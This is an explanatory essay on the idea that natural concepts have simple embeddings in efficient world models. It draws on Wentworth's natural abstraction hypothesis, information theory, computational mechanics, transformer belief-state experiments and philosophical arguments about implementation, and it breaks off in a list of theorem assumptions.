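# Natural concepts as simple embeddings in efficient world models

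## The proposal and the problem it answers

A natural concept is a concept that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured, rather than because of custom or convenience. Philosophers debate a closely related idea, natural kinds, which are categories that match real divisions in nature. Artificial intelligence researchers are also interested in natural concepts because they want to know whether a machine that learns about the world by itself will end up with concepts that people can recognise and use.

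The forum writer DragonGod proposes that a natural concept has a simple embedding in most efficient representations of the universe. The simpler those embeddings are, or the easier they are to point to, the more natural the concept is. A world model is an internal model that a person or machine uses to predict an environment. A representation is the form in which a world model stores its information, such as a code, a set of variables, or the activations of a neural network. An embedding of a concept is the rule for reading the concept's value off a representation. (In machine learning, "embedding" can also mean a vector of numbers.) The embedding is simple if the rule is short and takes little computation to run, given the representation. To point to a concept is to specify its embedding so that the concept can be used, for instance as a goal.

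### Trees in a forest of molecules

The proposal rests on an argument that John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made in 2020. Suppose someone builds a simulation of a forest that follows every molecule. The simulation predicts everything about the trees, including which of them will fall in the next storm. But its variables are the positions and velocities of molecules, and none of them marks a molecule as part of a tree. Anyone who wanted to count the trees, or to give a machine the goal of protecting them, would still have to write a rule for identifying trees from the positions and velocities of molecules.

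Learning about trees and specifying the embedding of "tree" are therefore separate tasks, and a system can do the first perfectly without the second being done. Similarly, a good enough predictor of human behaviour would contain the concept of "human values" somewhere, but without a label. Wentworth (2021) writes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about quantum states. So a goal in human terms needs concepts on the human scale. *Convergence of abstractions*, an undated research statement, says that if a system's world model already represented human values accurately enough, engineers could build a relatively simple optimiser around the model that points to that representation, but that this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

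Trained neural networks are easier to search than the forest simulation. Wentworth observed that they often hold "tree" in one neuron, or in one direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activations of many neurons. Experiments on image generators support a slightly weaker claim. *GAN Dissection* (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures. It compared the area of a picture where each unit of the network was active with a segmentation, which maps the pixels that show a tree, a door and so on. The pictures contained more trees when the tree units were forced on, and fewer when they were forced off.

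A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), measured the size of the effect. In a network trained on outdoor scenes of churches, the researchers removed the 20 units most specific to trees. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. This took 20 units rather than one, and almost half the tree pixels remained, but a rule that uses 20 numbers is still far shorter than one that uses every molecule in a forest. The network had formed these units without any labels for trees, though the researchers could find the units only because they had a segmentation that already identified the trees. This is a smaller-scale case of Wentworth's distinction between learning a concept and pointing to it.

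### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth offers an explanation for why a network that never saw the word "tree" would form a distinct representation of trees. He proposes that a concept such as "tree" summarizes whatever about a system is relevant far away from it. In one of his examples, a gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, collisions in a box of gas make each particle's position and speed unpredictable, but the total energy, number of particles and volume stay constant, so only those numbers remain useful for prediction.

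The same reasoning applies to trees, though they are messier than gases. Someone a hundred metres away can use a tree's height and species, but not the thermal motion of one molecule in its bark. A predictor with limited resources is better off storing the summary and discarding the rest.

Part of this rests on Wentworth's telephone theorem, which he described to Daniel Filan in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The theorem covers worlds where things act directly only on their neighbours. It says that the only information that stays relevant over a long distance is information passed along almost perfectly, because noise wipes out the rest. The theorem does not yet extend to minds. When Filan asked which agents would use these summaries, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not explicitly address the question so far.

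The natural abstraction hypothesis is the general form of the explanation, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* Wentworth split it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds, artificial ones included, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

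He regarded the first two as matters for experiment and hoped for theorems on the third. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divided the hypothesis differently. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that particular mathematics about redundant or conserved information describes those abstractions well. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. They found mixed evidence from neural networks for the first claim. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful models had more similar representations than weaker ones.

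The hypothesis alone is not enough to help with pointing, because two minds might share a continuum of slightly different tree concepts, and a rough pointer would not single out any of them. In a reply to readers of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth says that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. None has others arbitrarily close to it, so a pointer that lands near enough to one is unambiguous.

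Wentworth's evidence is how fast people learn words. On AXRP he gave the example of "apple". An image of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort such images into apples and everything else, and a learner with no initial bias would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to settle on one. (His example was a one-megabyte image, which is eight million bits, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A baby needs only one or two, so something must rule out most of the possibilities beforehand. Natural abstractions would do this, but so would innate biases peculiar to humans, which a machine need not share.

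The same exchange with readers includes an example of something that is easier to point to than to read. Wentworth suggested that the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree is a natural abstraction because it is informative about many trees in many places. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its sequence would carry no information about anything far away and would lose that status. People can talk about the sequence, study it and work out what it would predict without computing it, even though no human brain can hold it.

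Some doubt that the world itself explains so much of the agreement between learners. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), different learners arrive at similar concepts because they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. The strongest pressure is to compress. An atomically precise description of an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum often suffice. Agreement of this sort can be fragile. Standard image classifiers agree with people about apples, but adding a barely visible pattern to a picture of an apple can make them classify it as a toaster with high confidence.

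DragonGod's proposal does not depend on who is right about this. It requires that efficient representations contain a simple embedding of the concept, which either shared pressures or the structure of the world could produce. But as the toaster example shows, such an embedding may be of a neighbouring concept, even if it yields a rule that agrees with "apple" on every ordinary photograph.

### DragonGod's two criteria

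Charlie Steiner, another forum writer, raised a different objection in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts from late 2022. He argued that there are too many natural abstractions, since people use "human values" to refer to many concepts and it is hard to see why only one of them would be natural. DragonGod replied in *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* that naturalness comes in degrees, so even if there are many candidates, AI systems would tend to use the most natural among them.

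DragonGod gave two accounts of what makes a concept more or less natural. The first is about learning. Every learning algorithm has inductive biases, meaning that it favours some hypotheses that fit its data over others. On this account, a concept is natural if most algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently are strongly biased towards it. It is more natural the more of them have this bias and the stronger the bias is.

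The second account is about what a representation contains. In DragonGod's words, "Most efficient representations of our universe contain a simple embedding of the subset", and the concept is more natural the simpler its embeddings are, or the easier they are to point to, "in aggregate". "Subset" seems to be left over from a companion post, where the concept was a privileged part of human values; the general claim should say "concept". "Most efficient representations" could mean either the representations that rank highest in efficiency or the majority of the efficient ones. The majority reading fits better, because the first criterion is about most algorithms and because an aggregate has to cover more than a few top-ranked representations.

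A concept can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider a gear with a rotational velocity and a temperature, and a mixed quantity that adds a multiple of one to a multiple of the other. A world model that stores both numbers can produce any such mixture with two multiplications and an addition, so the mixture has a very simple embedding. Yet nothing would lead a learner to favor a mixture of three parts velocity and five parts temperature. If the second criterion required only a short reading rule, it would admit endlessly many of these mixtures alongside temperature itself. Ease of pointing may exclude some of them, since pointing to a particular mixture requires specifying its multipliers. Conversely, a learner could lean heavily on a concept but store it in so tangled a form that only a long rule would recover it.

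The two criteria also require different tests. Applying the first requires studying how algorithms learn. The second, which is the subject here, applies to a finished representation, regardless of what produced it.

DragonGod added three footnotes. The first defines learning the universe as acquiring a world model that predicts future events effectively. It adds that the demand for efficiency suggests the model and the inferences drawn with it should have low data, time and space complexity, relative to what the best learners could attain. In the other two footnotes, which concern the aggregate, DragonGod suggested that algorithms, and likewise representations, might be weighted in inverse proportion to their efficiency. Taken literally, this would give the least efficient ones the most weight.

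Without some condition of efficiency, the second criterion would not work. The forest simulation predicts perfectly but has no simple embedding of "tree". On AXRP, Wentworth mentioned another case, in which an agent behaves optimally while encrypting all its inputs and decrypting all its outputs, with what looks like pure noise in between. An efficiency condition easily rules out the simulation, because running it would take more computation than anyone has. Encryption is harder to rule out, because some ciphers need little computation, and a representation that scrambles itself may still count as efficient unless the standard is strict.

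DragonGod presented all of this as tentative. The reply to Steiner is labelled "Unconfident", and in it DragonGod admits to having no firm philosophical grounding on abstractions yet. In the companion post, which puts the question to other readers, DragonGod warns more strongly that the statements are not formal definitions, may not even be correct, and are meant only to point in the right direction. It is also not clear that the reply solves Steiner's problem. DragonGod guessed that the most natural concept in the area is not the set of values that people would be happy to see powerful systems pursue, but a minimal model of what the various versions of those values have in common, and one reader took this guess as a concession.

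### Bits, programs and hidden variables

Turning the rough idea into a definition requires a few tools from information theory, computer science and statistics. The example of an invented forest is enough to show how they work.

Entropy, H(X), is the average number of bits needed to state the value of X. Suppose that half of all plots in the forest hold an oak, a quarter hold a birch, an eighth hold a pine and an eighth are empty. A good code uses 0 for oak, 10 for birch, 110 for pine and 111 for empty. The average message is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits long, and no code that lets a reader recover every plot has a shorter average. The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average number of bits still needed by somebody who already knows Y. Let Y be the answer to "is it an oak?". Half the time the answer is yes and no more bits are needed. The other half of the time an average of 1.5 more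 bits are needed, so H(X|Y) is 0.75 bits.

Now let Y be the position of every molecule. Given any definite meaning of "tree", these positions determine where the trees are, so the conditional entropy of the tree map is zero. It is also zero when Y is the state of a network with a neuron that tracks trees perfectly. Conditional entropy measures how much information is missing, but not how hard it is to extract the information that is there, so both representations get the same score even though the difference between them is what needs explaining.

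Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a particular code. With the code above, the row oak, oak, birch, oak, pine, oak, birch, empty takes 14 bits. A plainer code that spends two bits on every plot would take 16. In a wood full of pines, the plainer code would give the shorter description, because the first code spends three bits on each pine. Rules have description lengths too. The rule "Read neuron 412" is short, while a rule that spells out which arrangements of molecules count as bark or leaf is very long. Description length begins to capture what makes an embedding simple, but it depends on the choice of code.

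Kolmogorov complexity loosens that dependence by letting any computer program serve as the description. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny K, since a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is the record of the tosses and x is the same record backwards, K(x) is still about a million, but K(x|y) is tiny, since the program only has to reverse its input. Similarly, a concept with a simple embedding may be complex on its own but simple *given the representation*.

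K has drawbacks as a measure. Changing the programming language can shift it by up to a constant, which matters when the rules are short. No program can compute it for every string. It also ignores running time, so a ten-line rule that takes a century to finish counts as simple.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what is observed. Suppose that 90% of oak leaves and 10% of birch leaves have lobes, and that somebody picks two leaves from one tree, which is equally likely to be an oak or a birch. If the first leaf has lobes, the chance that the second does too rises from 50% to 82%. For somebody who already knows that the tree is an oak, the chance is 90% whatever the first leaf looks like. The species is the latent variable, and it accounts for all the information each leaf gives about the other. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth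 treats trees, cars and other people as latent variables of human world models in this sense, and describes human values as a function of them.

### Four missing definitions

Even with these tools, four quantities in DragonGod's second criterion remain undefined, including efficiency and the simplicity of an embedding. A world model can often save time by using more storage, or need less data by doing more computation, and the footnote gives no way to weigh these resources against each other. The simplicity of an embedding could be a description length, a K(x|y), or some measure that also accounts for running time.

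Ease of pointing also differs from simplicity, though DragonGod separated the two only by a slash. In a network of 1,024 neurons, every rule of the form "read this neuron" is equally simple, but it takes ten bits to single out the right one. Finally, "tree" may be a single neuron in one representation and a thousand-line program in another, and DragonGod's suggestion about weights does not settle how to combine such scores into one degree of naturalness.

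## What makes a representation efficient

The obvious way to measure a representation's efficiency is by length: if two codes preserve the same facts, the shorter one is more efficient. But two codes of the same length can represent a concept in very different ways, as a small invented world shows.

### Three codes for one small world

A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three tokens (words or other units of text) follow, each equally likely to be either of the topic's two words: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. Possible outcomes include "cat, dog, cat" and "saw, saw, hammer". The coin flip and the three word choices give 16 equally likely outcomes, so the entropy is four bits, which is also the shortest possible average code length.

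A factored code uses one bit for the topic (0 for animals, 1 for tools) and one bit for each word choice (0 for cat or hammer, 1 for dog or saw), so "cat, dog, cat" becomes 0010. A raw code ignores the topic and encodes each token separately. Each token could be any of four words, so it takes two bits, and an outcome of three tokens takes six. A scrambled code assigns the 16 four-bit codewords to the 16 outcomes at random, so "cat, dog, cat" might become 1011 and "cat, dog, dog" 0100.

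All three codes determine the topic, but the rules for reading it differ.

| Code | Length of an outcome | Rule for reading the topic | Bits needed to state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 4 bits | Read one position out of 4 | 2 |
| Raw | 6 bits | Read one position out of 6 | 2.58 |
| Scrambled | 4 bits | Check the codeword against a list of the 8, out of 16, that stand for animals | 13.65 |

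The last figure is log₂ 12,870, or about 13.65, because there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 codewords from 16. Only 8 of those choices leave the topic readable at a single position, so a random scrambling has about a one in 1,600 chance of doing so.

The gap widens quickly in larger worlds. With twenty tokens instead of three, an outcome takes 21 bits in both the factored and the scrambled code. Naming the topic's position in the factored code takes 4.4 bits, while listing the animal codewords in the scrambled code takes about two million bits.

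A code can also be longer than necessary and still be easy to read. The raw code is 50% longer than it needs to be, but the topic appears in three of its six positions, once for each token. If any copy will do, it takes only one bit to specify the half of the positions that contain the topic.

*Condensation*, an essay about a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, makes the general point. Shannon's optimal codes put compression above everything else, and a good compressor such as arithmetic coding produces a string that nobody can use before decompressing it. People often imagine the shortest program for some data as a kind of elegant scientific theory of the data, but nothing in the mathematics prevents it from being an incomprehensible mess. (Eisenstat's own theory scores a code by how much of it one must read to answer questions.)

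The scrambled code is almost as short as the factored one over many outcomes, even counting the table needed to look up what each codeword means. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 codewords to 16 outcomes, so specifying the table takes 44 bits. That is a lot for describing a single outcome, but a world model can use the same table for every outcome it records. After a million outcomes, the table makes up about a thousandth of one percent of the total length.

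Arbitrary tables become very long as worlds grow. With twenty tokens the table takes about 41 million bits, which is a good reason to expect that no efficient model contains one. But a scrambling need not be arbitrary. The cipher in Wentworth's example of the encrypted agent can be a short program, so a penalty on length barely affects it.

### Why limited resources favour explicit concepts

In a footnote, DragonGod asks for economy in data, time and storage. A representation with an explicit variable for the topic helps with all three. Suppose a predictor has to forecast the last of ten tokens in the small world. There are 1,024 possible histories of nine words. A predictor that treats each history separately needs 1,024 forecasts, and it has to see each history several times before it can estimate the probabilities well. A predictor with a topic variable needs only two forecasts and a rule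 that assigns each of the four words to a topic. It can pool data from all 512 animal histories because they lead to the same forecast.

Computation time matters because a world model makes many predictions from the same stored state. If that state is scrambled, the model has to unscramble it for every prediction that depends on the topic. Storing the topic in a directly readable form can take a little more memory, but the model then has to extract it only once. This saves the most time when each step of a computation can do only a little work, as in a layer of a neural network.

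Storing a shared definition only once can save many bits. Suppose a concept's definition takes D bits and n different predictions use it. Writing the definition out each time takes nD bits, while storing it once and referring to it with a p-bit pointer takes D + np. With D = 1,000, n = 50 and p = 12, the repeated version takes 50,000 bits and the shared version takes 1,600. A 12-bit pointer can pick out one entry from a library of 4,096. The same saving underlies description length in general. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a model can hold a repeating pattern once, so the code for the data need not repeat it.

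With these figures, sharing a definition saves space from the second use onwards. It never saves space if the definition is no longer than the pointer, or if only one prediction uses the concept. "Tree" helps predict shade, birds, timber and falling branches. "Tree that a left-handed person has touched on a Tuesday" helps predict almost nothing, so storing it would not make a model more efficient. The reuse argument therefore covers only concepts that many predictions need, and not those that matter a great deal to people but help with few predictions.

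The argument also assumes that all fifty predictions can use exactly the same definition. If each needs a slightly different version of "tree", the model must also store the differences, and several narrower concepts may work better. The argument concerns where a model stores a definition and leaves open what form the result takes. A single shared routine could produce a tangled result, as long as every later step could untangle it with little computation.

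Limited storage also makes a representation lose fine detail as the data become more varied. *Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect with methods from statistical physics. It describes a representation as a probability distribution over a fixed number of yes-or-no features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. To cover more varied data, the representation gains a new broad feature, readjusts so that describing one item still takes the same number of bits on average, and drops its finest feature. In one illustration, a representation of Earth's animals that expands to cover the animals of many planets loses the difference between whales and dolphins.

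Repeating these steps leads from any starting point to the same distribution, in which the probability of a combination of features depends only on the most detailed feature present. The small trained networks came closer to this distribution with broader data and deeper layers. But the result describes the statistics of the features, whatever they stand for, so two networks could both reach this distribution without sharing any concepts. The analysis also assumes that each new broad feature is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the old ones, which need not be true of real discoveries.

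### Information for observers with limited computing power

Because entropy and Kolmogorov complexity ignore running time, neither can explain why a predictor would need "tree" at all. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes running time into account. They fix a time limit, T, and consider every program that can do two things within it: state the probability of any given data set, and generate random data sets with those probabilities. From these programs they select the one that minimises

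|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data, X, using the program's probabilities. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining term is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the observer.

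Pseudorandom generators show how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from the older measures. Such a generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is only k, since the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with reasonable time limits, the time-bounded entropy is close to n, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. To that observer, the string looks almost entirely random and contains almost no structure to learn.

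This partly deals with the encrypted agent. Encryption makes a program longer and slower without improving its predictions, so the program that minimises the total contains no needless cipher. A program close to the minimum could still contain one, because a cipher might add only a few thousand bits to a model of many billions. But the agent must also contain the key, because it needs the key to decrypt its own outputs. Someone who can inspect the whole agent could therefore decrypt first and then read the concept. The rule for doing this is longer than a rule for reading one neuron, but still fairly short.

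The measure also gives a reason why concepts such as "tree" appear at all. Finzi and colleagues studied elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, and the networks quickly learned to predict it, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, and nearly everything counted as random. Under rule 54 they kept improving as computing power increased, and epiplexity was high.

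Rule 54 is as short as the other rules, and its extra structure comes from patterns such as gliders, small arrangements that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A predictor without enough computing power to apply the rule 48 times can still do well if it can identify the gliders and predict how they interact. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could write out the intermediate rows. At first, the direct approach gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computing power grew. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step approach suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

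The two approaches correspond closely to using a concept of "tree" and simulating every molecule. If the interpretation is right, an efficient representation contains a high-level concept only when the observer has enough computing power to learn it, but not so much that the concept is unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues think that extra computing power rarely makes such concepts unnecessary for natural data, where it should usually reveal more structure. Their evidence for gliders is indirect, because they measured description lengths and training losses and inferred from these what the networks had probably learned.

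Efficient representations can also depend on how the data are presented. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final board position, so the network could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the board came first, and the network had to predict the moves that had led to it. The board-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first network was also much better at judging which side was ahead, and it solved chess puzzles about equally well. The games were the same, so which concepts are worth storing depends on more than the world the data describe.

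Epiplexity measures how much structure a good model holds, but this single number can't tell apart two programs of the same length that differ in the way the factored and scrambled codes do. Identifying the distinctions that every good predictor has to make requires a different kind of result.

### Causal states

The strongest uniqueness result for prediction comes from a branch of physics called computational mechanics. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider a system that produces an endless sequence of symbols. They sort its possible pasts into groups, called *causal states*, putting two pasts in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

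Suppose the small world keeps producing words forever and its topic never changes. Any past made of animal words gives the same forecast, that every future word is equally likely to be cat or dog. Any past made of tool words gives a different forecast. So there are exactly two causal states, the two topics, and an observer needs to remember only one bit of the past, however long it is. An observer who has not yet seen a word is in neither state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the theory to rows of magnetic spins and calls such temporary conditions transient states, because the system may pass through them but does not return.

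A causal state preserves everything in the past that helps with prediction, so no other grouping can predict better, but some can predict equally well. For example, an observer could remember the last word, which gives four states (cat, dog, hammer and saw) and takes two bits of memory instead of one. These four states split the two topics into smaller pieces. More generally, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that every state of an equally good predictor lies entirely inside one causal state, apart from cases with zero probability.

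To see why, suppose an observer merges "the last word was dog" with "the last word was hammer". In the merged state both topics are equally likely, so the next word could be any of the four and its entropy is 2 bits. If the observer knew the topic, the entropy would be only 1 bit. The merged state occurs half the time, so the average entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5. In general, a mixture of two different forecasts is more uncertain than the forecasts are on average. A predictor that merges parts of two causal states must therefore lose accuracy.

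A further theorem shows that, among all the groupings that predict as well as possible, the causal states take the least memory, measured by entropy. Another shows that any grouping that predicts as well with as little memory is the same as the causal states, except perhaps for the names of its groups.

A function maps the states of any optimal predictor to the causal states, however the predictor stores its information. This is useful for DragonGod's proposal because it means that every optimal predictor contains an embedding of the topic, and of any other concept that depends only on the causal state. The arguments about saving storage could not give such a guarantee for all the predictors in a clearly defined class.

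The theorem does not guarantee that the embedding is simple. An optimal predictor might store a scrambled record of the last hundred words, and the rule that recovers the topic could then be very long. Even in the predictor with the least memory, the states can be labeled arbitrarily. Suppose a world has 16 causal states that differ in four independent yes-or-no respects. The theorem determines the 16 states, but it equally allows a factored code, which uses one bit for each respect, and a scrambled code, which assigns the four-bit labels arbitrarily.

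The theorem also excludes some concepts because they make no difference to the future. In the endless version of the small world, the causal state does not record whether the first word was cat or dog, although this is a definite fact. The causal state is also not always the best thing to store. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that an observer who cares only about the near future can use less memory, because it can merge pasts that differ only in their distant consequences.

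The proofs also rely on strong assumptions. The observer knows the exact probabilities of all sequences and predicts only from the past. The symbols and time steps are discrete, the system has no spatial extent, and its statistics never change. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected that some of these assumptions could be relaxed. But the theorems cover only perfect predictors, and no real model of the universe predicts perfectly.

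### Belief states in transformers

Experiments can test whether trained networks, which are also imperfect predictors, store something like causal states. The tests use *hidden Markov models*, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the hidden state, so they assign a probability to each possible one. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*, which they update using Bayes' rule when a new symbol arrives. The belief states that the observer keeps returning to correspond to the causal states.

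*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. If they see 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If they see 1 and then 0, the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance that the next digit is 0 is 50% after either pair, but the probabilities for later digits differ. A network that stored only its forecast for the next token would lose this distinction.

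Generating a sequence is often easier than predicting it, because the generator has access to its hidden state, while the predictor has to infer it. Finzi and colleagues also saw this effect when they hid some of the rules that produced a sequence. Transformers learned to infer the missing rules from the sequence, though the program that generated the data contained no procedure for inferring them. An efficient predictor may therefore need concepts that describe its own uncertainty as well as the world.

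Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token generated by known hidden Markov models, then looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the network's 64 activations that best matched it. These sums closely reproduced the fractal.

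A flexible enough fit can find patterns that are not there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it was not a product of the network's design. A fit made on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another process emits two random bits followed by a third bit that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. If the network had stored only that forecast, distances between its internal states should have matched distances between the forecasts, but the match was weak, with an R² of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. Distances between the true belief states matched much better, with an R² of 0.95. The belief states could still be read as a weighted sum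 of activations, but only when the sum included all the layers together.

Optimal prediction does not require belief states to be this easy to read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, even though its belief states cannot be read off with weighted sums. So the simple embeddings in the trained networks come from the architecture and training method as well as the task. If DragonGod's "most efficient representations" means most of the possible ones, these experiments show only a small and unusual sample. They are better evidence about the representations that people actually build.

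The experiments were also small, with three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. For natural language or a board game, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also hadn't tested whether the networks used the belief states they stored. Later work began to address these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the transformer mechanism that combines information from different tokens, can carry out a restricted form of belief updating.

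One way to compress a belief state is to split it into parts. Ten independent components with three hidden states each have 59,049 joint states, so a general belief about them needs 59,048 numbers. If the beliefs about the components stay independent, 20 numbers are enough, two for each component. A factored representation therefore saves storage as well as making the concepts easier to read.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether transformers use this saving when the components influence each other. They simulated two agents that each receive the other's outputs and update their own hidden state. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the two agents remain independent if they start independent. A transformer trained on the combined sequence stored its belief about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream, and weighted sums of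 its activations recovered the beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced its belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left its belief about the other agent alone. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to matching the new belief. The method did not work for every process they tried, but where it did, the weighted sums captured something the network relied on. The researchers needed to know the correct belief states in advance to find the right sums, just as the studies of image generators needed pictures with the trees already marked.

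They proved that any sequence of paired symbols can be described as the work of two interacting agents, so the existence of such a description is no evidence that the agents are natural parts of the world. A division is good to the extent that it saves storage. They also showed that this saving can disappear when an observer sees only a coarser version of the sequence, in which several symbols look the same. The beliefs may then no longer separate, and the network may need more dimensions. People and machines usually observe the world at this coarser level, so an efficient representation of a world made of separate parts can still mix those parts.

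## How to measure the simplicity of an embedding

The requirement that an embedding be *simple* is essential to DragonGod's criterion, because even arbitrary concepts have embeddings. The small world of animals and tools has 16 possible outcomes, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to divide them into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Any code that gives each outcome its own codeword contains all 65,536 of these concepts, since a table with 16 entries is enough to decode any of them. They include "animals", but also a concept that picks out seven outcomes with nothing in common. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also point out that if a neural network's representation loses no information, a flexible enough reader with enough training data can learn any task from it.

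### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for an object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton that takes no input. Such an automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. Suppose an automaton alternates between state A and state B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so each of the seven minutes has its own set of conditions. If we label the conditions of minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and those of minutes 2, 4 and 6 "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. With other labels, it would run any other such automaton.

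Some critics object that "a condition from minute 1, 3, 5 or 7" is not a natural state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. DragonGod can't rely on it either, because a proposal that defines natural concepts by their reading rules would be circular if it rejected strange rules for being unnatural.

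Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what happened to the rock, whereas an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. To follow the rule, the rock would have to move to a B condition whenever it was in an A condition, however it got there, but a small change in its surroundings could have sent it somewhere else. The labels would also have to cover any states the automaton did not enter on that run.

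These demands exclude less than we might hope. Chalmers shows that an object meets them for every automaton without inputs if it has a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). For automata with inputs, the object must also give the right outputs and keep a record of all its inputs. For example, a device that always outputs zero would count as running a program that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero either way, as long as the device had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

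Chalmers's remedy is to use automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A contrived labelling can still pass this test if every region records the previous condition of all the regions. An object with three regions must then triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large. Chalmers thought that even such objects should not count, but he left open which further condition would exclude them. Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, which concerns only the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one run of limited length.

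Chalmers's reply suggests two tests for a reading rule. The rule should keep working in situations that nobody used to construct it, and a contrived rule should be more complex than a genuine one.

### Untrained networks that seem to run algorithms

Researchers who study neural networks have encountered a formal version of the rock problem. They often use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They guess where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables, run the network on two inputs, copy the supposed variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

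A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the network's hidden state, h, with an alignment map, φ, which must be reversible. They treat some of the coordinates of φ(h) as the variable, swap those, and transform the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the method is empty. If φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

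- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

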